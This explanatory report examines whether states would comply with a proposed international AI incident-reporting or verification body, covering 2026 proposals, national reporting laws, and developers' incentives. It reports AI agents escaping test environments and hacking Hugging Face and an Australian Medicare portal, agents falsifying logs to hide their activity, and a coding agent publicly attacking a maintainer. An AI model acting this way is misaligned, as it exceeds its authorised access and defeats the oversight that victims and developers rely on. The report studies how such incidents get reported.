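# Will states comply with an international AI incident-reporting or verification body?

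## What the international body would do and what counts as compliance

An international body for artificial intelligence (AI) incidents would be an organisation, or a standing arrangement between states, that receives reports when advanced AI systems cause serious harm, or checks whether states and companies keep their commitments about those systems. As of December 2026, it is still a proposal. Heads of government, about 400 scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) have supported different versions of it. The version backed by the most governments would give the body no power to force a state to do anything.

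The proposals followed a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems escaped the environments where companies were testing them. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers and networks on their own) had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, as The Straits Times reports in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

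In cases like these, a private company holds the first-hand evidence. The developer, meaning the company or laboratory that trains or operates the model, keeps the records of what the model did and employs the people who watched it. An international body would start with none of this evidence, so it would depend on developers and governments for its facts. It would also depend on governments for any action that followed its conclusions.

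### Incident reporting and verification

The body might have either or both of two jobs. One is to collect reports of incidents. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or escaped its intended limits, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A government that learns of an incident sends the body a *notification*, a report of that event, soon after its discovery. The *trigger* is the condition that makes a notification due, which might be a certain number of people hurt, a sum of money lost, or an agent's entry into a computer system without authorisation. The body's staff would then compare the notification with earlier ones, question the reporting state, warn other states whose developers may have the same weakness, and issue a *finding*, a stated conclusion about what happened.

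Verification checks whether a state has kept a commitment. Suppose several states agree that no developer on their territory will release a model above a certain level of capability until independent experts have tested it. Verification usually starts with a *declaration*, a regular report that the treaty requires whether or not anything has gone wrong, such as a yearly list of all models above the agreed level with the date of each test. The body compares the declaration with whatever other evidence it can get from records, hardware or the models themselves, and then judges whether the state has complied.

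Compliance is easier to measure for scheduled declarations than for incident notifications. If a declaration due on 31 March has not arrived by 1 April, everyone can see that it is late. But when no notification arrives, the government may be hiding an incident or may have had none. A body that received ten notifications in one year and thirty in the next could not tell from the count whether AI systems had become more dangerous or governments more candid. Compliance is even harder to measure for near misses, because there may be no victim outside the developer who could complain.

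Incident reporting and verification can help each other. A body that holds a list of declared models can ask about one that appears in no incident notifications, and an incident may be the first sign that a developer skipped a required test.

### Reporting compliance and response compliance

*Reporting compliance* means giving the body the information a state owes it, accurately, completely and on time. A state can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the others. A notification that arrives three weeks after a three-day deadline may be accurate but too late to help another state protect its hospitals. A prompt notification may omit the name of the model, so that other users of the model don't know to switch it off.

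*Withholding* is failing to pass on information one has, whether by silence, delay or omission. If a developer never told its government about an incident, the government has not withheld anything from the body, although from outside the two cases look alike. The distinction affects the remedy, because a developer's failure to report is a problem for national law, while a government's is a problem for diplomacy.

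*Response compliance* means acting on the body's findings, either at home or against another state. At home, a government might order a developer to fix a containment failure. Against another state, it might protest, restrict trade or stop sharing technology. *Non-enforcement* means failing to act on a finding when a response was available.

A single figure for "compliance" would hide the difference between reporting incidents and acting on the body's findings. A state might report every incident within a day and ignore every finding that comes back. Another might report nothing, yet shut down a dangerous system after the body published a finding based on *independent information*, meaning evidence from a source other than the developer or the state concerned.

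Compliance in the strict sense requires a legal obligation, and none of the proposals described below yet obliges a state to send AI incident reports to an international body. For now, a state can comply only in the looser sense of keeping a political promise about AI incidents.

### What the lack of coercive power means in practice

*Coercive power* is legal authority to enter premises, seize evidence, or impose fines or sanctions without the state's consent. National police forces and regulators commonly have some coercive power over companies on their own territory, but the proposed body would have none over states.

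Suppose a security firm in one country traces an attack on a power company to an AI agent operated by a developer in another country, and tells the body. The body can write to the developer's government, ask for the logs, offer to send experts, and call a meeting of member states. If the government declines, the body can say so publicly. It cannot enter the data centre, copy the logs or question the engineers, so it may have to report that it could not establish what happened. Any further pressure has to come from states that choose to apply it.

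States can still agree to inspections in advance by treaty, and many treaties work this way. Inspectors then enter with the state's consent, and a state that later refuses them entry breaks a legal duty and faces whatever consequences other states decide to impose. So an obligation can be legally binding even when nobody can force the state to obey it. Critics who say that an AI agreement "lacks teeth" sometimes mean that it is not binding and sometimes that nobody can enforce it, and a treaty could fix the first problem without fixing the second.

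### The four links

The body can have any effect only if the developer detects the incident and tells its government, the government then tells the body, and states then act on the finding.

A developer cannot assume it will detect an incident when the AI system it is monitoring can interfere with the monitoring. The US broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, which are the first thing an engineer would read to find out what had happened.

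The rates at each link multiply, as the following table shows with numbers **invented for illustration**; nobody has measured these rates for AI incidents. Each rate applies only to the incidents that got through the previous link, and the last row assumes that the body reaches a finding on every incident it hears about.

| Link | Invented rate | Incidents left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the incident | 0.8 | 80 |
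| The developer tells its government | 0.6 | 48 |
| The government tells the body | 0.5 | 24 |
| States act on the finding | 0.5 | 12 |

Multiplying the first three rates gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, so 24 percent of incidents reach the body. If half of those lead to action, the body prompts action on only 12 percent of all incidents, even though none of the four rates looks very low on its own.

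With the same numbers, perfect detection would raise the share of incidents that reaches the body from 24 percent to only 30 percent, while perfect reporting by developers would raise it to 40 percent and perfect reporting by governments to 48 percent. Fixing the weakest step can therefore raise the share most. Nobody knows which step is weakest for AI, and the answer probably differs from one country to another.

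The average reporting rate can also mislead, because governments have more reason to hide some incidents than others. Suppose that half of all incidents are mild and half are grave, and that governments pass on 80 percent of the mild ones they know about and 20 percent of the grave ones. The average is still 50 percent, and the body still hears of 24 incidents in 100. But it hears of fewer than 10 percent of the grave ones (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096), which are the incidents it exists to catch.

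The body could also learn of incidents from independent sources outside the reporting chain. If victims, journalists or foreign security researchers alerted it to one in five of the 76 incidents lost in the chain, it would learn of about 15 more, raising the total from 24 to 39 even if no state became more honest.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The proposal with the widest government support is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, launched on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones of the day. The signatories ask companies to develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency,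 "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The statement's request to governments and regional organisations covers incident reporting. A separate request concerns the international institution, whose three tasks include verification. The statement therefore does not say that the new institution would receive the incident reports. None of the institution's tasks is coercive; convening states, for example, only means inviting them to meet. Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), points out that the statement is not binding, sets up no UN agency and specifies no thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate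 all of this.

Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb would also prefer a new institution of that type within the UN, but he called this a personal preference and left the form open so as not to lose governments that have reservations about the UN. The same article reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause in AI development. Both choices make it easier for hesitant governments to sign, but they also leave open most of what would decide whether a body could work.

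Press reports differ on how many countries signed. InfoCom's headline gives 22 countries, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries plus the European Commission. The published list has 22 names from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Finnish-language release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries.

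The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Stubb told reporters that he hoped to bring in the United States and China and that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the day it launched and repeated its request for an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

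The text stayed open for further endorsements, and the organisers held an online meeting on 28 October with leaders from 31 countries. Romania's foreign minister took part and offered his country's expertise, particularly for thematic groups, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Experts from interested states are due to discuss possible international mechanisms next, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, which cites the Norwegian government's website. Attending the meeting is weaker evidence of support than signing the text, so the 31 countries should not be counted as new signatories.

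### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China, the two countries that lead AI development, are instead pursuing a channel between themselves. On 20 September, after talks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that Chinese state media mentioned only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI. On 25 September, after a summit that week between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping, the US government announced that the two sides would set up an incident channel and continue their talks on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence".

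A channel of this kind has no secretariat. It covers only the third link, with the other government taking the place of the international body. Much of it was undecided when VOA asked specialists how it might work. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected the two sides to look instead at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

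These triggers would lead to very different sets of reports. Under Triolo's, states could have to report an intrusion that caused no damage. Chan's would exclude near misses, which would provide most of the early warning. Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Such a breach would meet Triolo's test if it happened between the two powers, and might or might not meet Chan's.

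Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on the threshold for telling each other. He added that the channel would probably need its own technical staff. VOA's account gives no agreed deadline for a notification either, and without one neither side could say that the other was late. Triolo thought the channel could be useful in times of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

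Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results of September may already be close to the most the US and China can achieve, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expected even less and saw a first conversation about risks as the realistic goal.

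VOA reported that the next round of talks would take place around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen that month. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. In the remarks reported by The Straits Times in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he did not mention the incident channel or say whether the separate round of talks took place or what it settled. His is also only one party's account. He described a commitment about how armed forces behave, and did not mention notifying anybody or any way to check compliance.

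### The scientists' letter and the Paris declaration

On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter that comes closest to combining the two functions in one body. They asked for an international body to oversee containment standards for advanced models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of significant security incidents, which they thought should eventually be public. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. These details come from Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story.

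A public registry would give the body an alternative to coercive power, since journalists, insurers and other governments could see which developers kept appearing in it. It would also give governments another reason not to report an incident. The word "eventually" perhaps reflects this, because a delay lets a state report while the matter is sensitive and face publicity later. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments by industry are not enough, but Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the Union's existing AI Act was sufficient for the risks from rogue AI systems.

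The most recent of the four texts dates from 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and companies together in Paris. His office, the Élysée, published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The next day the Dutch foreign ministry posted the same text with a list of signatories, as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The signatories listed were nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

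Here too the press counts vary. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted six countries and ten companies, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed and that the declaration remained open. Five of the nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already signed the Call in September. Britain and France were new. Germany, Singapore and Spain had signed in September but were not on the list.

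The signatories declare themselves "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" in general, but on specifics they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This is weaker than the September text, whose signatories asked UN members to explore an institution. The language on whistleblowers is firmer. Policy makers commit to offer secure and confidential channels for employees who want to raise concerns about systemic risks. If governments keep that promise, it may matter more for reporting than the reporting clause does, because an employee who speaks up gives the government a source of information that the developer does not control.

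Critics focused on enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth. In *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before." His complaint is about voluntary standards for the AI industry, and it applies mainly to the first two links, where a national regulator could have the coercive power that an international body lacks.

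The two lists of signatories also differ. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies that signed in Paris, but the US government did not. The companies have therefore signed a statement in favour of sharing timely information, but if one of them has a serious incident, the government best placed to compel a full account has not promised in either text to pass it on.

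## How a government learns of an incident from a developer

A government can report only what it knows, and for many AI incidents it knows only what the developer has told it. The best-documented example comes from Australia, where in November 2026 a minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an OpenAI agent that had broken into a government website in June.

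### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had set an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from the tabled documents, puts the break-in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, still 18 June in the United States. According to OpenAI, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server.

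OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence so far suggested no wider compromise of the network. But no Australian agency had noticed the intrusion. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

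OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach late, when it searched back through old training and test runs after the July attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had written up the breach by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an unsigned blog post, counts 84 days from breach to email, but it takes the first date in American time and the second in Australian time. In a single time zone the figure is 83. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days, and then knew for at least 29 days before it told the Australian government.

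A legal duty to report could have shortened only the 29 days. To shorten the other 54, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents' outside connections more closely while they were running, which is a matter for safety rules rather than reporting rules.

The message then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI sent it at 2.42 in the morning to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that mailbox once a day and found the email on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, after a weekend. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny, which relays The Guardian's reporting. So a government can still be left uninformed when a developer reports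 on time, if nobody has told the developer whom to contact.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when he met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, early in September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman had not known about it, though others in the company had. Kwon said that as the company learned of the breach it was "trying to come up with a standard to apply". His testimony is reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. At the same hearing, on 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that it was currently up to them whether to notify the authorities.

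A year earlier, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, OpenAI had described formal incident plans with escalation thresholds, on-call staff and close coordination between teams including safety, legal and policy. Those plans may well have existed for incidents that affected OpenAI's own products, but Kwon's testimony suggests that they did not specify when to tell an outsider harmed by an OpenAI agent.

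The case also complicates the chain from developer to government to international body, because OpenAI is an American company and the government it told was not its own. If a body had existed in September, Australia could have notified it as the victim, but the United States, as the developer's home country, would have been better placed to demand the logs. A treaty that makes only one of the two responsible for reporting gives the duty either to a state with less access to the facts or to one with less reason to report them.

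### Singapore asks for immediate notice

On 13 October Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and many others had asked the major AI firms for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong, according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency*. He wanted notice in real time because the companies learn of problems first. *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he acknowledged countries have to work with these firms because the firms have the technology, platforms and resources, and that he called the talks a work in progress.

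Two days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, replied that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. He gave no deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

Lehane's promise applies only once OpenAI is "confident", and OpenAI decides when that is. The company had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. It said, in a statement reported in Bot Mutiny, that it meant to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete. If it had become confident only in September, it could have sent its email on the day it did without breaking the promise. A deadline that runs from the first reasonable suspicion would close this loophole but cause more false alarms.

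Lehane had a case for some delay. The review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. He also said that some governments want a deep analysis, while others want to hear as soon as the company knows. A short alert followed by a deep analysis would satisfy both groups.

Singapore has so far chosen not to impose a rule. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told parliament on 6 October that the authorities ask developers for information and access to models where appropriate but do not require it, partly because a rigid requirement might lead companies to cooperate less (The Straits Times, *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*). A small state whose companies and agencies depend on foreign models has reason to worry about reduced cooperation. But under this approach, OpenAI was waiting for a deadline that the government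 preferred not to set.

At the online meeting of 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then made a more modest proposal, suggesting that interested countries and companies run a small pilot, starting with common categories of incident and an agreed list of what to share. He pointed out that users of AI systems also run into serious failures and near misses, which may not trigger existing reporting duties. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, leaders of eleven more countries, including France, had endorsed the Call for Control since its launch in September, so Wong could recruit from a larger group than the original signatories.

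### What the law requires of developers

The strongest duties are in the European Union. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must give the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. Signatories also agree to watch news reports and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a channel for reporting. Such a channel could matter in a case like Medicare, where the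 victim might see a symptom before the developer looks at its logs.

Two American states have their own reporting laws. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours.

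Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write in a Project Syndicate commentary, published by the Slovenian newspaper Delo, that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord on superintelligence that technology executives signed at the White House in September commits their companies to find and fix security problems, but Lee and Hedlin say it does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. They add that President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report breaches and hacks but is not a regulator.

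China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to remove unlawful content promptly and to report it, along with misuse by users, to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that these rules are not directly tied to catastrophic events, though they set up a channel to the government. The rules would be a poor fit for an agent that escaped a test, unless it also produced forbidden content. Lee and Hedlin see a second difficulty in how China divides the work among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission and others. Many of the people with the most technical knowledge work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs.

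| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
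| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A safety incident defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| US federal law | No general duty | None | None | None |
| White House accord | No duty to notify regulators | None | None | None; the accord is voluntary |
| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | Unlawful content and misuse by users | "Promptly" | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

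None of these rules was written with an international body in mind, so a government that receives a report may be unable to pass it on. The EU has the clearest provision for sharing reports abroad. Under the AI Act's confidentiality article, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if the two sides have an agreement that protects it. The article leaves open whether they could share it with an international organisation. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. The federal government could decide whether to share a Californian report, but only if a state agency had sent it one.

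Most countries host no frontier developer and have even fewer means of learning about an incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the legal texts of nineteen such countries and the EU, provision by provision, in four areas, including serious-incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions were active in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.

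Most reporting duties in these countries come from laws written for other purposes. A bank, for example, might have to report an AI failure because it already reports computer failures to its supervisor. Such a duty falls on the company that uses the model, because the older law regulates that company. Schwab and colleagues found that the model's developer seldom has any binding duty to report. The Medicare agent was running inside OpenAI and had no Australian deployer, so a duty on local users of AI would not have applied to it.

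### Triggers that wait for harm

A company can obey a reporting law and still not report an event that falls outside the law's definition. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote a set of criteria, drawing on existing AI laws and older rules for disease, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, and applied them to real cases.

Their eight criteria form a flowchart for deciding whether to "escalate" an event for international coordination, "alert" others to it, or "discard" it. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause of the event and whether the law excludes the subject, as it often does for military uses. Under the third criterion, the assessor immediately escalates events that involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model),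 or loss of control by the developer, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The fourth groups small incidents that share a cause. The rest cover the kind and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage, and near misses.

They applied the flowchart to ten incidents and escalated five:

- state-backed cyber-espionage with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code
- mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok
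- psychological harm to users of chatbots
- a Russian influence campaign
- the seeding of AI training data with propaganda

Two more cases led to alerts. In one, researchers got into an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, a military targeting system, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The flowchart drops that last case because AI did not cause the shooting, even though the developer allegedly had a warning and did not pass it on.

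Five out of ten is not a detection rate, because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk and assessed them themselves in a walkthrough. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different judgments. The deepfake and chatbot cases are the weakest of the five. Neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm, and both escalated only because Gomez and colleagues combined many small harms into one large one.

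Gomez and colleagues conclude that, in most cases, both the EU AI Act and SB 53 require harm before a duty to report arises. This requirement is a poor fit for the events developers are best placed to see, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights. A developer may notice the theft within hours, while any resulting attack may come months later in another country. The developer doesn't know whether the theft has led to harm, and the victims don't know about the theft. Gomez and colleagues call this a "detection asymmetry" and regard it as an argument for mandatory reporting, because the developers who can see the hazard also have the least incentive to report it.

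The paper's account of SB 53 is mostly accurate, but the thresholds it cites, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, define a "catastrophic risk". A theft of weights or a loss of control can count as a critical safety incident even if it injures only one person. The paper's example of a moderate incident that the law misses, a breach that causes 10,000 users psychological harm, is still not covered because it involves no bodily injury.

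The second qualification is that the one trigger that needs no harm is narrower than it looks. Gomez and colleagues point to the clause on a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls. It applies only outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that falsified logs during the attack on Hugging Face might meet these conditions, but a lawyer for the developer could dispute each one.

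The EU's Code of Practice is somewhat better on this point than the Act. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a case in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. The report would be due even if no one had used the stolen copy.

The California law would probably not have covered the Medicare breach, because nobody was injured and nothing published so far suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. It is less clear whether the EU rules would have covered it, even if the victim had been European. A break-in with no known harm to people may not be serious enough, and the Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the EU market, while this agent was internal. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the breach could have gone directly to the highest level as a loss of developer control.

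If developers must report every odd action by every agent, the office that receives the reports will miss the important ones. Some harms also never start or stop on a particular day. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule that required a notification for each would be useless. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers measure such conditions continuously and report an abnormal rise, much as banks do with fraud losses. That would require agreed definitions of harm, which do not yet exist.

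### What companies publish voluntarily

In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large advanced economies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct as part of the Hiroshima Process. Under the code, developers of advanced AI should work towards sharing information about incidents. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has published companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about how they follow the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among those that have answered.

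One part of the questionnaire covers incident management. In this part, a company describes the procedures it says it has, such as how it finds weaknesses and who handles them. The questionnaire does not ask companies to report each incident when it happens, so a company could answer it fully in a year in which it had an incident and told nobody.

Other voluntary disclosure is patchy. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found no public information on any, though a company may have a framework it does not publish. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's standard level, and Google said it aimed to share information about a model that posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. Both promises cover what a model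 can do, not incidents that have already happened. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed to share information with one another on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is unclear how much they have used the agreement. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had set up a 24-hour line of communication with government agencies for particular kinds of risk.

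Lehane told reporters in October that, for findings from its continuing review, OpenAI lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named and publishes a general description if it declines. This spares the victim embarrassment, but a government reading the public account may be unable to tell whether one of its agencies was the victim.

### Why developers stay silent or speak

The sources explain liability more clearly than any other motive for not reporting. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI that has relied largely on press reports. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he asks why companies have not contributed to it after eight years. A victim who sues for damages must show a harm, and a company's internal record of its AI incidents lists harms and their causes. In American litigation, the plaintiff can demand such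 records. McGregor points to a jury's March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending, as a sign that courts are starting to treat software as a product that can be defective.

The result may be worse than silence, because a company that fears its own records has a reason not to investigate properly. McGregor says many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without the word "harm". He thinks governments should begin with security incidents, where officials and companies already have habits of disclosure and the politics are easier. He also thinks the industry needs a blameless culture like aviation's. Security reporting would cover the break-ins of 2026 but not the chatbot cases, where lawsuits are most likely.

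Reputation and competition also discourage reporting. A company that reports an escape looks less careful than a rival that reports nothing, although the rival may not have looked for one. A full report could also show competitors what an unreleased model can do and how the company tests it. These pressures may ease once one company has disclosed an incident. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed hacks by their own systems. OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier for them to come forward, but it also prompted at least one search. Anthropic's head of safeguards, David Orr, told the Australian inquiry that his company had been running a long investigation since that attack and had found no breaches of Australian government systems.

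A developer may also delay reporting because it is unsure what happened. In August OpenAI had a finding from a huge retrospective search, and a false alarm to a foreign government would also have been embarrassing. Doubt is hard to distinguish from reluctance, because in both cases the company will say it is still investigating.

Companies also have reasons to report incidents. Lehane said that safety serves OpenAI's commercial interest and called for mandatory reporting, audits and independent review, according to *OpenAI支持透明通报AI安全事故 具体时限由各国制定*, a report in the Singaporean Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Even if such statements are discounted as public relations after a scandal, both OpenAI and Anthropic had something to lose from an angry government. At the time of the hearing, they were awaiting clearance for large data centres in Australia from which they planned to buy computing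 power. A common rule would also bind their rivals, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of reporting.

A self-interested company would report an incident when it expects to lose less by reporting than by keeping quiet. Let D be what it loses, through lawsuits and lost contracts, if the incident becomes known by any route. Let S be the additional loss if others discover that it kept quiet, and p the probability of that discovery. The company loses D if it reports and an average of p × (D + S) if it doesn't, so it does better to report when p is greater than D / (D + S).

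Suppose, with invented figures, that D is $10 million. If S is only a fine of $1 million, the most that California can impose for one violation, the company gains by reporting only when the chance of discovery is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If S is $30 million, the threshold falls to 25 percent. For a grave incident D is larger, so the same fine leaves the threshold even higher. The calculation leaves out conscience, criminal liability and employees who may speak up. A company will also report more readily if it expects others to read its silence as a bad sign.

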